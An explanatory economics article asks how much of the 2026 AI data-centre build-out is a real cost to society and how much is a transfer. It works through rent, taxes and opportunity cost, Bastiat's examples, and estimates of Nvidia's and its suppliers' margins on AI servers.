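# Is AI infrastructure spending a real cost or a transfer, and how do economists measure wasted capital?

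## The spending, and the difference between a payment and a cost

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence models, the specialised chips inside them, and the substations, cables and cooling plant that serve them. A few very large American technology companies buy most of it. Four of them together expect to spend more than $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, and AI is the main reason this spending has grown so fast.

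People disagree about what society would lose if all this equipment turned out to be useless. Some say the money has only changed hands. Investors have less, chip makers, builders and power companies have more, and the total is the same. Others say society has lost the electricians' working hours and the electricity, whoever holds the money now. Economists had distinctions for this question long before computers, but applying them requires knowing something about what the money buys.

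### What the money buys

Most of the spending is capital expenditure, which buys assets that should last more than a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. The building costs about $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add roughly $0.4 billion. The computers cost $5.6 billion, at $40 million per megawatt, assuming that 70 per cent of the capacity goes to graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and their servers. The total is $8.2 billion, a little over two thirds of it for computing hardware.

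In older data centres, the building took a larger share of the spending. That share has fallen because the new chips draw far more power per rack. A rack of conventional servers might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and ordinary airflow could cool it. A rack of AI chips can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, so it needs liquid cooling and much heavier electrical equipment. The whole campus uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, almost continuously.

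Company accounts show similar proportions, with most of the money going into the equipment that the companies expect to replace soonest. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, put about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, to which it assigns useful lives of six years. The other 35 per cent went into data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft's share of short-lived assets, mainly processors, was higher, at about three quarters of the $45.2 billion it spent in the quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

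A training run, the long computation that produces a model, uses chips that somebody has already bought, along with electricity and researchers' time, so these accounts do not record it as a separate purchase of equipment. When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents computing capacity for a run, its rent helps pay for hardware that the owner has already recorded as capital expenditure, and adding the two counts the same chips twice. Capital expenditure leaves out the electricity and the researchers' time, so it understates what AI uses, but adding up every AI company's outlays would overstate it.

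### Who spends it, and how much

The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the few very large firms that own most cloud data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected the capital expenditure of five of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) from regulatory filings and management forecasts, and used it to forecast economic growth. The five firms' total spending was flat at around $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose by half in 2024 and by 69 per cent in 2025. It is forecast to rise by another 98 per cent in 2026.

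| Five hyperscalers, from Wachter and Wachter | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The percentages are rough. They compare the firms' worldwide spending with the American economy alone, which makes the shares too high, and the spending includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting the 2022 level of spending, as a rough measure of everything other than the boom, would leave about $600 billion for 2026, but some of the earlier money went to AI and spending on warehouses may have grown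 since. The figures also leave out some AI spending. Wachter and Wachter put the 2025 spending of xAI and four smaller cloud companies at a further $38 billion, and Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supply themselves.

Newer forecasts have raised the total slightly. At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald put the combined forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for the year. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year before. With the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle, the total would reach about $800 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded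 supply. The companies expect to spend more again in 2027.

The firm that uses a data centre often does not own it. Meta, for example, has committed to fund 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings. Property developers, infrastructure funds and lenders hold a growing share of the assets. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital, much of it debt, will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion cost of the hyperscalers' additional computing needs between 2025 and 2028. These arrangements determine who bears the loss if a project fails, but do not directly affect the amount of copper and other materials it uses.

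Van Nieuwerburgh compares AI investment with earlier infrastructure booms. American railway investment averaged about 2.4 per cent of GDP between 1865 and 1890. The interstate highways took 1.6 per cent between 1956 and 1973, electrification 1.1 per cent between 1905 and 1925, and the telecom and fibre-optic boom 0.8 per cent between 1996 and 2003. His figure for AI is 2.8 per cent a year from 2025 to 2032, which would exceed them all. Unlike the others, though, it is a projection. It assumes that builders will complete as much as 200 gigawatts of announced and planned American capacity, compared with about 50 installed now, and that each gigawatt will cost as much as it does at the model campus. Builders may well abandon some of those plans.

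A share of GDP measures what buyers paid, and prices include more than the cost of production. Two booms with the same share of GDP can therefore take very different amounts of labour and material from the rest of the economy.

### Resources, opportunity cost, transfers and rent

Real resources are the labour, materials, energy, land and equipment that a project uses up or ties up, as distinct from the money paid for them. A data centre uses up electricians' time and the power that runs its chips, but it only ties up resources such as land and transformers, which somebody else could use later.

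The opportunity cost of those resources is the value of their best alternative use. If the electricians would otherwise have wired a hospital, the opportunity cost of their work on the data centre is the value of that hospital wiring. Wages are usually a fair estimate of this cost, because another employer would have had to pay about as much for the same work. They are a poor estimate when the workers would otherwise have been unemployed, because society then gives up much less than the workers are paid.

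A transfer is a payment that changes who holds wealth without using up resources. A 5 per cent sales tax on the campus's $5.6 billion of computers would move $280 million from the owner to the state treasury, and only the paperwork would use up resources. Many American states waive this tax for data centres, which leaves the money with the owner. These exemptions can still influence where companies build, according to research by Gargano and Giacoletti that Van Nieuwerburgh cites.

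Economic rent, which has little to do with rent in the everyday sense, is the part of a seller's income above what was needed to get the good produced. Suppose a developer pays $100,000 an acre for pasture beside a substation, and the farmer would have sold for $10,000. Society gives up $10,000 worth of grazing per acre, and the remaining $90,000 is rent, a transfer from the developer to the farmer. Unlike a tax, rent is included in the purchase price and isn't listed separately on the invoice. In AI infrastructure, the seller who matters most is the chipmaker, since computing hardware is the largest expense.

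With these terms the step from a payment to a cost is a short sum:

cost to society = payment − economic rent − taxes on the purchase (net of subsidies) + harm that nobody pays for

The last item covers harms such as noise, or greenhouse gas emissions that carry no price. These harms mean that the payment can understate the cost as well as overstate it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the $8.2 billion for the campus includes $2 billion of rent and $0.3 billion of tax, and that the neighbours bear $0.1 billion of harm from noise and fumes. Subtracting the rent and tax and adding the harm gives a cost to society of $6 billion.

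Subtracting the seller's rent from the price works when suppliers could have made more of the good at about the same cost, but not when supply is fixed. Microsoft's recent spending, for example, includes higher prices for memory. If memory makers are already producing all they can, the extra money is rent to them, but every memory chip that goes into a data centre is also one that a phone maker does not get, and the phone maker might have paid nearly as much for it. In that case the rent should not be subtracted, because the chip's value to the phone maker is part of what society gave up. How much of a price to subtract therefore depends on whether supply can grow, and the answer may differ between chips, memory and electricity, and from one year to the next.

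### How governments count

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether a road or a regulation is worth having, and they have written rules for it. *The Green Book* (2026) requires UK government departments to value goods and services at their opportunity cost. Officials start from market prices, remove taxes and subsidies, and look for another way to value a good if its market price is misleading. This can happen, for example, when a supplier with market power charges far more than its inputs cost.

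The official definition of a transfer is narrower than the one above. It covers only money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return, such as taxes, grants, fines and social security payments. Buying a chip is therefore not a transfer, even at a very high price. The rent in that price is still excluded from the cost, because analysts are instructed to value inputs at what they could have produced elsewhere.

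Wages count as a real cost, even though they pass from an employer to a worker, because the worker gives up time that had other uses. The UK government includes the income tax taken out of the wage in the cost of labour, because that tax is part of the value of what the worker produces.

The guidance illustrates the rule with a government loan to a business. Both the loan and its repayment are transfers. The social benefit is the goods and services that the business produces. The social cost is the workers and premises that the business keeps from other firms, which might have made better use of them. The financing of a data centre is much the same, with a bank or an investment fund in place of the government.

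Officials may either leave transfers out or enter each one twice, as a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient. Both methods give the same net gain, but they give different ratios of benefits to costs. Suppose the campus with a true cost of $6 billion brings society benefits of $9 billion. With transfers left out, the net gain is $3 billion and benefits are 1.5 times costs. Entering the $2.3 billion of rent and tax on both sides raises costs to $8.3 billion and benefits to $11.3 billion. The net gain is still $3 billion, but the ratio falls to 1.36.

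Although departments leave transfers out of the total, they must show separately who ends up better off and who worse off, and they may give more weight to money that reaches poorer households. To calculate a group's weight, they divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A pound that goes to a group with half the national median income therefore counts as about £2.46. With this weighting, a payment from rich shareholders to low-paid workers counts as a gain to society even though it creates nothing, so departments must also present the unweighted figures.

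The American rule is much the same. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on analyzing federal regulations, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to exclude transfers from their cost and benefit estimates and discuss them separately, as effects on distribution.

Both governments wrote these rules for public decisions within their own countries, and no company has to follow them. The British rules count only effects on residents of the United Kingdom, so they would treat rent paid to a foreign chip maker as a loss, although it is no loss to the world. The world is the more sensible boundary for a build-out whose suppliers, owners and users live in many countries. Once a data centre is built, the money spent on it is a sunk cost. Officials deciding whether to keep it running would ignore that money but count the power it would continue to use. A judgement on whether anyone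 should have built it has to include the whole cost.

For AI, that judgement depends on two questions. The first is how much of the $720–740 billion that four companies expect to spend in 2026 is a cost to society, after subtracting the rents and taxes that are transfers. The second is whether what this cost buys is worth more, counting everyone who gains from it, than what the same labour, power and materials would have produced elsewhere.

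## The argument that the money only changes hands

Some people would say that hardly any of that $720–740 billion is a cost to society, because every dollar of it reaches somebody. In full, their reasoning has four steps:

1. Every dollar that a company spends on a data centre is income for somebody else.
2. Whoever receives the dollar can spend or invest it.
3. If the data centre fails, the investors' loss therefore has a matching gain somewhere else.
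4. Society as a whole is no poorer.

The argument starts with accounting. The $5.6 billion that pays for the computers at the model campus goes to a server maker, which pays a chip designer, which pays a chip factory, which pays engineers, a power company and the makers of its machines. Every dollar ends up as somebody's wages, profit, interest, rent or tax. Axios' *The great AI wealth transfer* (2026) makes the same point: "One person or company's spending is, mechanically, another company's revenue or person's paycheck."

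The same article quotes Bank of America analysts, who wrote that "a generational transfer in free cash flow is taking place". Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. Amazon's free cash flow will probably be more than $12 billion below zero for 2026, while chip makers are taking in large amounts of cash.

The second step is also sound, because the spending does not destroy the money. A dollar buys as much for a chip maker's shareholder as it did for Amazon, and the shareholder may well put it into a hospital or a new company.

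Before the fourth step, prominent defenders of the boom tend to add the condition that the technology must be useful. Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as telling journalists that "someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money" and that many others would make a phenomenal amount. According to Fortune, Altman, who has an obvious interest in the matter, still expected "a huge net win for the economy" because the technology would be valuable. Coy (2025), in *Who Cares If AI Is a Bubble?*, wrote that which investors win or lose "won't matter to the general public", but what people do with the capacity will. The four steps lack this condition, so they would apply equally to a data centre in which nobody ever ran a program, which is a reason to distrust them.

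The argument has two versions, which differ in who gains. In the supplier version, the gain goes to the firms and workers who build and equip the data centres. The economic historian Brad DeLong predicted something like this in August 2025, in *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences*. He wrote that the big technology companies were spending out of fear of losing their existing businesses, and that the gains would go largely to the sellers of "picks and shovels". These include Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment. In the user version, the gain goes to people who get AI services so cheaply that the providers never recover what they spent.

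The user version of the argument works only if the services are worth having. Meta spent $77 billion trying to build a virtual-reality "metaverse", by the economics writer Noah Smith's account, and almost nobody wanted the result outside gaming and a few niche uses. The episode would be harmless under the supplier version, because Meta's engineers and suppliers still received the money, but users received very little.

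### Three purchases of $1 billion

The supplier version of the argument is easiest to test on purchases that the buyer never gets any use out of. Suppose a company makes three such purchases for $1 billion each.

The company first buys scrubland beside a power line. The land has no other use, but speculators had bid up its price because they expected data centres there, which are never built. The company has lost $1 billion, the previous owner has gained $1 billion, and the land is unchanged. Apart from a few hours of lawyers' work, this purchase is a pure transfer, and all four steps hold.

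The company then builds a data centre and never switches it on. Suppose the builders and equipment makers compete so hard that the $1 billion they receive only just covers what their labour and materials could have earned elsewhere. They are no better off than they would have been without the project, so nobody's gain offsets the company's $1 billion loss. Society has lost $1 billion worth of whatever those people would otherwise have built, less any scrap value.

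Finally, suppose the company spends $1 billion on chips that cost $500 million to make, and leaves them in their boxes. Half of the money pays for the engineers, materials and factory time used to make them, and the other half is economic rent. Provided the chip maker could have produced more chips at the same cost, $500 million of the purchase is a real cost and $500 million is a transfer.

| $1 billion spent, with no use from the result | Change for the buyer | Change for sellers and workers | Change for society |
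|---|---|---|---|
| Land with no other use | −$1 billion | +$1 billion | 0 |
| Data centre, priced at cost | −$1 billion | 0 | −$1 billion |
| Chips at twice their production cost | −$1 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The third step of the argument is wrong because it treats a seller's income as a gain. An electrician who could have earned the same amount wiring a hospital is no better off for working on the project. Sellers gain only the part of the price that is economic rent, and the land was the only item whose price was entirely rent.

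Free cash flow has the same gap. When the company buys the chips, its free cash flow falls by $1 billion, but the chip maker's rises by only about $500 million before tax, because the chip maker had to pay for production. The missing $500 million is also somebody's income, as a believer in the four steps would reply, but people had to work to earn it, and the chips they made are sitting unused in boxes.

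Actual AI spending mixes all three purchases, and the share that is a transfer depends heavily on the chip makers' profits.

### Bastiat's window and Bastiat's soldier

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat attacked the same reasoning in 1850, in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*. In its best-known example, a shopkeeper's son breaks a window, and onlookers console the father by saying that such accidents keep glaziers in work. Bastiat agrees that the glazier gains six francs of business. But the father might otherwise have spent the six francs on a pair of shoes, so the shoemaker loses the same amount. The father could have had a window and new shoes, and now has only a window. Total business is unchanged, and society is poorer by the value of the window.

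A defender of AI spending could fairly object that nobody is breaking anything, since a data centre is a new asset that its owner hopes to use. Another of Bastiat's examples fits better. The government taxes a village 1,000 francs and conscripts one of its men, and the money keeps him for a year in the garrison town of Metz. Shopkeepers in Metz gain the trade that the village's shopkeepers lose, so, as Bastiat puts it, "the money involved and its circulation are the same in both cases". But the man spends 300 days on parade that he would have spent digging and labouring in the village.

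This answers anyone who moves from the second step to the fourth. Money circulates whether or not the work it pays for is useful, so its circulation is not evidence that the work did no harm. Bastiat ridiculed Napoleon for reportedly having ditches dug and refilled so that the wages would spread wealth among the workers. He asked readers to imagine that the state took their labour instead of their money, and made them build roads no one would travel and palaces no one would live in. Everyone would then see that the labour was lost. Paying people to do the work only hides the loss, because those who receive the wages escape their share of it.

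Bastiat's example was a soldier the army did not need. He had no objection to paying for soldiers the country needed for its security, but he objected to counting a soldier's pay as a benefit in itself. By the same reasoning, the wages of the people who build AI data centres are not an argument for building them, just as the income of Metz was not an argument for a larger army. This does not show that the data centres are wasteful.

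He was also writing about taxes, which people have to pay, whereas investors choose to put their money into AI. Their choice is some evidence that they expect the data centres to be useful. If they turn out to be wrong, just as many working days will have gone into the data centres.

The size of the loss depends on what people would otherwise have done with the resources. The economist Tyler Cowen called this the key question about the AI boom in Marginal Revolution's *Some simple economics of AI and macro cycles* (2025). He guessed that the owners would have used the resources less urgently and left more of them idle until a good opportunity came along. If so, the loss from a failed data centre would be smaller than its price, but still well above zero. Bastiat also made an exception for idle labour, and accepted public works as a temporary measure in a hard winter.

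### Bubble wealth as counterfeit money

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, has argued that the rise in AI share prices, which he believes is a bubble, also takes something from people who neither pay for the data centres nor get paid for them.

In *The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money*, an October 2025 column, Baker asks readers to imagine a counterfeiter who prints trillions of dollars that nobody can tell from real ones. The counterfeiter and his friends spend the money, and the people who sell to them prosper. Exposing the fraud would end those sales and the jobs that depend on them, so it would look like an attack on the economy. But the counterfeit money only gives its holders a claim on houses and doctors that already had other uses, without adding any more of either, and the extra demand raises prices for everyone else.

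Baker argues that overpriced shares do the same. Shareholders who have grown rich on AI can buy several large homes in San Francisco or New York, where houses are already scarce. They can pay doctors for elaborate cosmetic surgery, which leaves those doctors less time for other patients. A renter in Seattle who owns no shares can therefore lose from the boom.

Baker's argument is a good reply to the idea that gains and losses stay among investors and suppliers. It is weaker evidence that society as a whole is poorer, because much of what he describes is itself a transfer. The house in San Francisco still exists, and somebody lives in it. Moving a doctor from one group of patients to another is a loss to society only if the first group needed the doctor more. Most people would think it did, but that is a judgement about rich and poor, like the one British officials make with their income weights.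 Baker's clearest example of a real cost is that, without the boom, the workers who build data centres "might be building things we need more, like housing". That example does not depend on the counterfeit money.

The comparison is also inexact because a counterfeiter makes new money, while a shareholder who sells shares gets existing money from a buyer, who then has less to spend on other things. Rising share prices increase total spending mainly because people who feel richer save less or borrow more. The newsletter econjared cites an estimate that each extra dollar of stock-market wealth adds 2.8 cents to consumer spending. A $1 trillion rise in AI shares would then add about $28 billion, roughly 4 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on long-lived assets this year. At that rate shareholders spend only a small fraction of their paper wealth, though a rise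 of many trillions would still put noticeable pressure on prices.

AI companies may eventually earn enough to justify their share prices, in which case their shareholders will have been spending real income early. Baker acknowledges that he and others may be wrong to call AI stocks a bubble.

Baker also accepts that a crash would not automatically bring back the houses and doctors. *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good* compares the economy to a bathtub with an open drain and two taps, one for spending by the rich and the other for spending by ordinary workers. The bubble has the rich people's tap fully open. When it bursts, that tap slows to a trickle and the water level falls, which represents a recession. The lower level leaves room to open the workers' tap, through lower interest rates or more public spending on things like health care and education, but policymakers have to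 choose to do so. After the technology bubble burst in 2000, the United States took four years to recover the jobs it lost in the recession that followed. Baker calls the obstacle to a faster recovery political rather than economic. Whatever the cause, people without work suffered a real loss, and nobody received a matching gain.

### When users get what investors lose

The user version of the argument is stronger because it counts something the money produced. DeLong (2025), in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, reprinted part of a post by Smith and added his own case for it. Smith compares AI to airlines, which are enormously useful but have made very little profit. Once a flight is due to leave, an extra passenger costs the airline little, so rivals with empty seats cut their fares towards that cost. Passengers benefit, but the fares may never pay for the aircraft.

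AI companies could end up in the same position. Once a data centre is full of chips, the main cost of answering one more question is electricity. If several firms offer similar models, competition can push prices down towards that cost, leaving nothing to pay for the chips. DeLong thinks this is the most likely outcome, with most of the value going to customers as user surplus, the benefit they get beyond what they pay.

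A further reason to expect this, according to DeLong, is that Google, Facebook and Amazon want to protect their large profits from search, social media and shopping. A popular AI assistant from another company could take those customers away, and they would rather give away an adequate assistant of their own than let that happen. His precedent is Netscape, whose web browser threatened Microsoft's hold on personal computing in the 1990s. As DeLong (2025) recalls in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, Microsoft supplied its own browser free with Windows and went on making its money from Windows and Office. He also warns that companies could design free AI services to capture people's attention for advertisers, in which case part of what investors lost would have funded services that leave users worse off.

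A year later, the evidence for DeLong's forecast is mixed. Prices have fallen. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price American firms paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, a drop of 41 per cent. Tokens are the fragments of words by which AI companies bill. Some of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September. Running costs may have fallen too, and a price cut that only passes on lower costs takes nothing from investors.

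Profits look better than he expected, at least at one company. Raso (2026), in *I'm Not Convinced The AI Bubble Exists*, cites the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which reports that it earns $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing. This is not a profit margin, because Anthropic has other costs, such as salaries. But a firm could not report a figure that high if competition had driven its prices down to the cost of electricity. When Anthropic rents computing, its payments also help a data-centre owner recover the original investment. If that became typical, investors would get their money back and users would still have their surplus, so users' gains would not be matched by investors' losses.

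Even if DeLong is right about profits, the users' gain need not equal the investors' loss. Let P be the price the owners pay for a data centre, and C the opportunity cost of the resources in it. Let R be what users pay for its services over its life, and V what those services are worth to them, both after subtracting running costs. The table gives invented figures for two data centres with the same P, C and R. It leaves out harm to bystanders and profits lost by rival firms.

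| $ billion (P = 1.4, C = 1.0, R = 0.5) | Formula | Very useful (V = 1.6) | Less useful (V = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | R − P | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Suppliers and workers | P − C | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Users | V − R | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Society | V − C | +0.6 | −0.3 |

In both cases the owners lose $0.9 billion and the suppliers gain $0.4 billion, yet society gains from one data centre and loses from the other. P and R cancel when the three groups' gains and losses are added up, because one group pays each amount and another receives it. So the transfer argument is right that these payments only change hands and that a loss to investors need not be a loss to society.

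But V and C remain, and nobody can calculate either from the fact that every dollar is someone's income. Society avoids becoming poorer only if V is at least as large as C, which DeLong does not take for granted. *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (DeLong, 2025) lists "wasteful overbuilding" separately from infrastructure that loses money for its owners but is valuable to society. If no transformative uses of AI arrive, he wrote in his August essay, people may remember the data centres as "an orgy of capital immolation".

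## Supplier profits: how much of the price is a transfer

Computing hardware accounts for $5.6 billion of the model campus's $8.2 billion, and some of the companies that supply it are extremely profitable. Part of their profit is economic rent, and therefore a transfer. No company reports its rent, but published accounts and estimates of what a chip costs to make allow a rough calculation. About $57 of every $100 spent on servers built around Nvidia's chips becomes operating profit for suppliers. Of that, about $43 is probably rent, though reasonable changes to the assumptions could put it anywhere from $26 to $55.

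### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The goods it sold cost about 25 per cent of revenue to produce, leaving a gross margin of 74.8 per cent. Research, sales and administration cost another $9.2 billion. The remaining $77.5 billion, 67 per cent of revenue, was operating profit. Data centre sales made up 93 per cent of revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so Nvidia's overall margins are a fair guide to its margins on AI hardware.

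Net income, which was $65.3 billion, is less useful here because it is measured after tax and includes gains on shares Nvidia owns in other companies. Those gains are unrelated to the price of a chip. Nvidia (2026) recorded $23.7 billion of them in the six months to July, a sixth of its income before tax.

Nvidia's investment gains were small in the October quarter. It earned $2.70 per share, or $2.68 on a second measure that leaves out investment gains and a few other items. On about 24 billion shares, the two-cent difference is roughly $0.5 billion. The second measure also leaves out some acquisition costs, which partly offset the gains, so the gains were probably between $0.5 billion and $1 billion after tax, less than 2 per cent of net income. Almost all of the quarter's profit therefore came from selling products. Later quarters may differ, because the company held $109.7 billion of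 stakes in other firms at the end of October, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026).

### What a chip costs to make

A B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Epoch AI, a research group, built up the figure part by part:

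- **Memory:** about $2,900. The chip has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, at around $15 per gigabyte.
- **Packaging:** about $1,100. This step joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC earns from packaging, and divided it by the number of chips.
- **Processor:** less than 15 per cent of the total, although it does the computing. TSMC cuts the two halves of each processor from silicon wafers that cost about $17,000 each.
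- **Everything else:** roughly $1,500, for power parts, circuit boards, testing, and the processors and memory lost when a finished package fails its test.

Many of these prices are secret, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain price a plausible range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The investment bank Raymond James had earlier made a similar estimate of about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

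Epoch AI's figure implies a gross margin of about 80 per cent and a price of about $32,000. That price is within the range of $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, once gave for a chip of this generation. Nvidia mostly sells larger assemblies, probably at lower margins, which would explain why its accounts show a gross margin of 75 per cent.

The $6,400 that Nvidia pays includes its suppliers' profits. TSMC (2026) reported an operating margin of 60.3 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, up from 50.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC 2025). Only about 40 cents of each dollar that Nvidia pays TSMC therefore covers labour, materials, energy and wear on machinery.

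### Following $100 down the chain

A company that buys AI servers usually pays a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which buys the chips from Nvidia and adds processors, storage, power supplies and cooling. Suppose Nvidia receives $70 of every $100 the company spends on servers. Nvidia's accounts show how it divides that $70, and Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200 is a rough guide to how Nvidia's suppliers share what it pays them. The table also assumes an operating margin of 50 per cent for memory makers, and 10 per cent for server makers and suppliers of ordinary parts.

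| Who receives the money | Income after paying the others listed | Operating profit | Resources used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker and its other suppliers | $30.0 | $3.0 | $27.0 |
| Nvidia | $52.4 | $46.8 | $5.6 |
| TSMC | $5.3 | $3.2 | $2.1 |
| Memory makers | $8.0 | $4.0 | $4.0 |
| Nvidia's other suppliers | $4.3 | $0.4 | $3.9 |
| **Total** | **$100.0** | **$57.4** | **$42.6** |

Nvidia earns more than four fifths of the profit, so the total depends mainly on how much of the server's price it receives. With the other assumptions unchanged, total profit would be about $47 if Nvidia received $55 of each $100, and about $64 if it received $80.

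The memory makers' margin matters much less, since raising it from 50 to 70 per cent would add only $1.60. However, Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending across chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Nvidia expects its own gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. If more expensive memory is the reason, some of Nvidia's profit will move to memory makers, and a data centre will use no more real resources than before.

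The table probably understates profit further up the supply chain. It counts everything TSMC spends as resources, but TSMC buys machines from ASML and other firms that also make a profit. Some of Nvidia's $5.6 may also be rent, if its engineers earn more than any other employer would pay them.

### Research and risk

Not all operating profit is rent, because Nvidia would not have designed its chips without the prospect of some profit.

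First, Nvidia's investors need a return on the money tied up in the business, which in July 2026 included about $109 billion in customers' unpaid bills, inventory and equipment. A generous return of 15 per cent a year on this sum would come to $4.1 billion a quarter, about 6 per cent of Nvidia's operating profit at the time.

The cost of a chip also includes past research. Nvidia spent more than $10 billion developing its recent chip designs, according to Huang. Epoch AI assumed that the company would ship 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, so the research comes to a little over $2,000 a chip. Adding it brings the cost of a B200 to about $8,500, still only 27 per cent of the price. Nvidia's operating profit already accounts for research, because the company subtracts its current research spending. That spending was $7.1 billion in the July quarter, a slightly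 larger share of revenue than the Blackwell research was of the chips' price. Subtracting the Blackwell research as well would count research twice.

The risk of failure is harder to price. Blackwell might have failed, and a firm that develops chips has to earn enough on its successes to pay for its failures. If only one such project in four succeeded, each success would have to cover $40 billion of research, or about $8,400 a chip, which is 26 per cent of the price. That would be a real cost, because engineers spent years on the failed designs too. More than 40 per cent of what Nvidia charges would still be rent.

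Nvidia is also taking new risks. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of company filings, says Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose to $390 billion, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory. That is five times its operating profit for the quarter. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a campus in Ohio, and customers owed it $81 billion at the end of October. If demand collapsed, it could lose much of what it has earned. Some of today's profit may be compensation for that risk, which would make the true rent lower than these estimates, though no public data show by how much.

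TSMC and the memory makers need a higher return per dollar of sales than Nvidia does, because they own factories. A plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The Bank of Italy paper also describes most of the hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high profits behind barriers that keep rivals out. When a firm like TSMC calculates its profit, it subtracts the wear on its factories but not the return its investors could have earned elsewhere. The estimates below treat half of the operating profit of TSMC and the memory makers as that return and half as rent. They treat all the profit of server makers and ordinary parts suppliers as necessary.

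| Each $100 spent on Nvidia-based servers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that reaches Nvidia | $55 | $70 | $80 |
| Memory makers' operating margin | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that chip research succeeds | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | certain |
| **Economic rent** | **$26** | **$43** | **$55** |
| **Cost to society** | **$74** | **$57** | **$45** |

The middle estimate is close to the earlier example, in which chips sold for twice their cost and half of the price was rent. That markup is too low for Nvidia alone, which sells a B200 for about five times what it pays to have one made.

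Buildings and power equipment appear to contain much less rent. Many firms can pour concrete and lay cable, so competition should keep prices near cost, although electricians and transformer makers may be earning some rent while they are scarce. If the buildings and power equipment contain no rent, the rent on the whole campus is the $2.4 billion in its computers, or 29 per cent of the $8.2 billion. The low and high cases give 18 and 38 per cent.

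The same percentages, applied to the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026, give about $210 billion of rent, with a range of $130 billion to $270 billion. These figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that the four companies spend two thirds of the money on Nvidia-based servers. Part of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses, and Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. A company that designs its own chip still pays TSMC and the memory makers, and often a design partner such as Broadcom, but it does not pay Nvidia's margin. So at least $450 billion of the year's spending, and probably more than $500 billion, is a real cost.

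### Taxes and national borders

Governments take part of these profits. Nvidia's tax bill for the July quarter was $11.8 billion, 16.5 per cent of its income before tax. At that rate, about $7 of the $43 of rent in the middle case goes to governments and $36 to shareholders. The tax changes who gets the money but doesn't change the labour and materials used to make the chip, so the whole $43 is still a transfer. Estimates of rent should therefore start from profit before tax, because starting from Nvidia's net income, which was 56 per cent of its revenue, would count the tax as resources used up.

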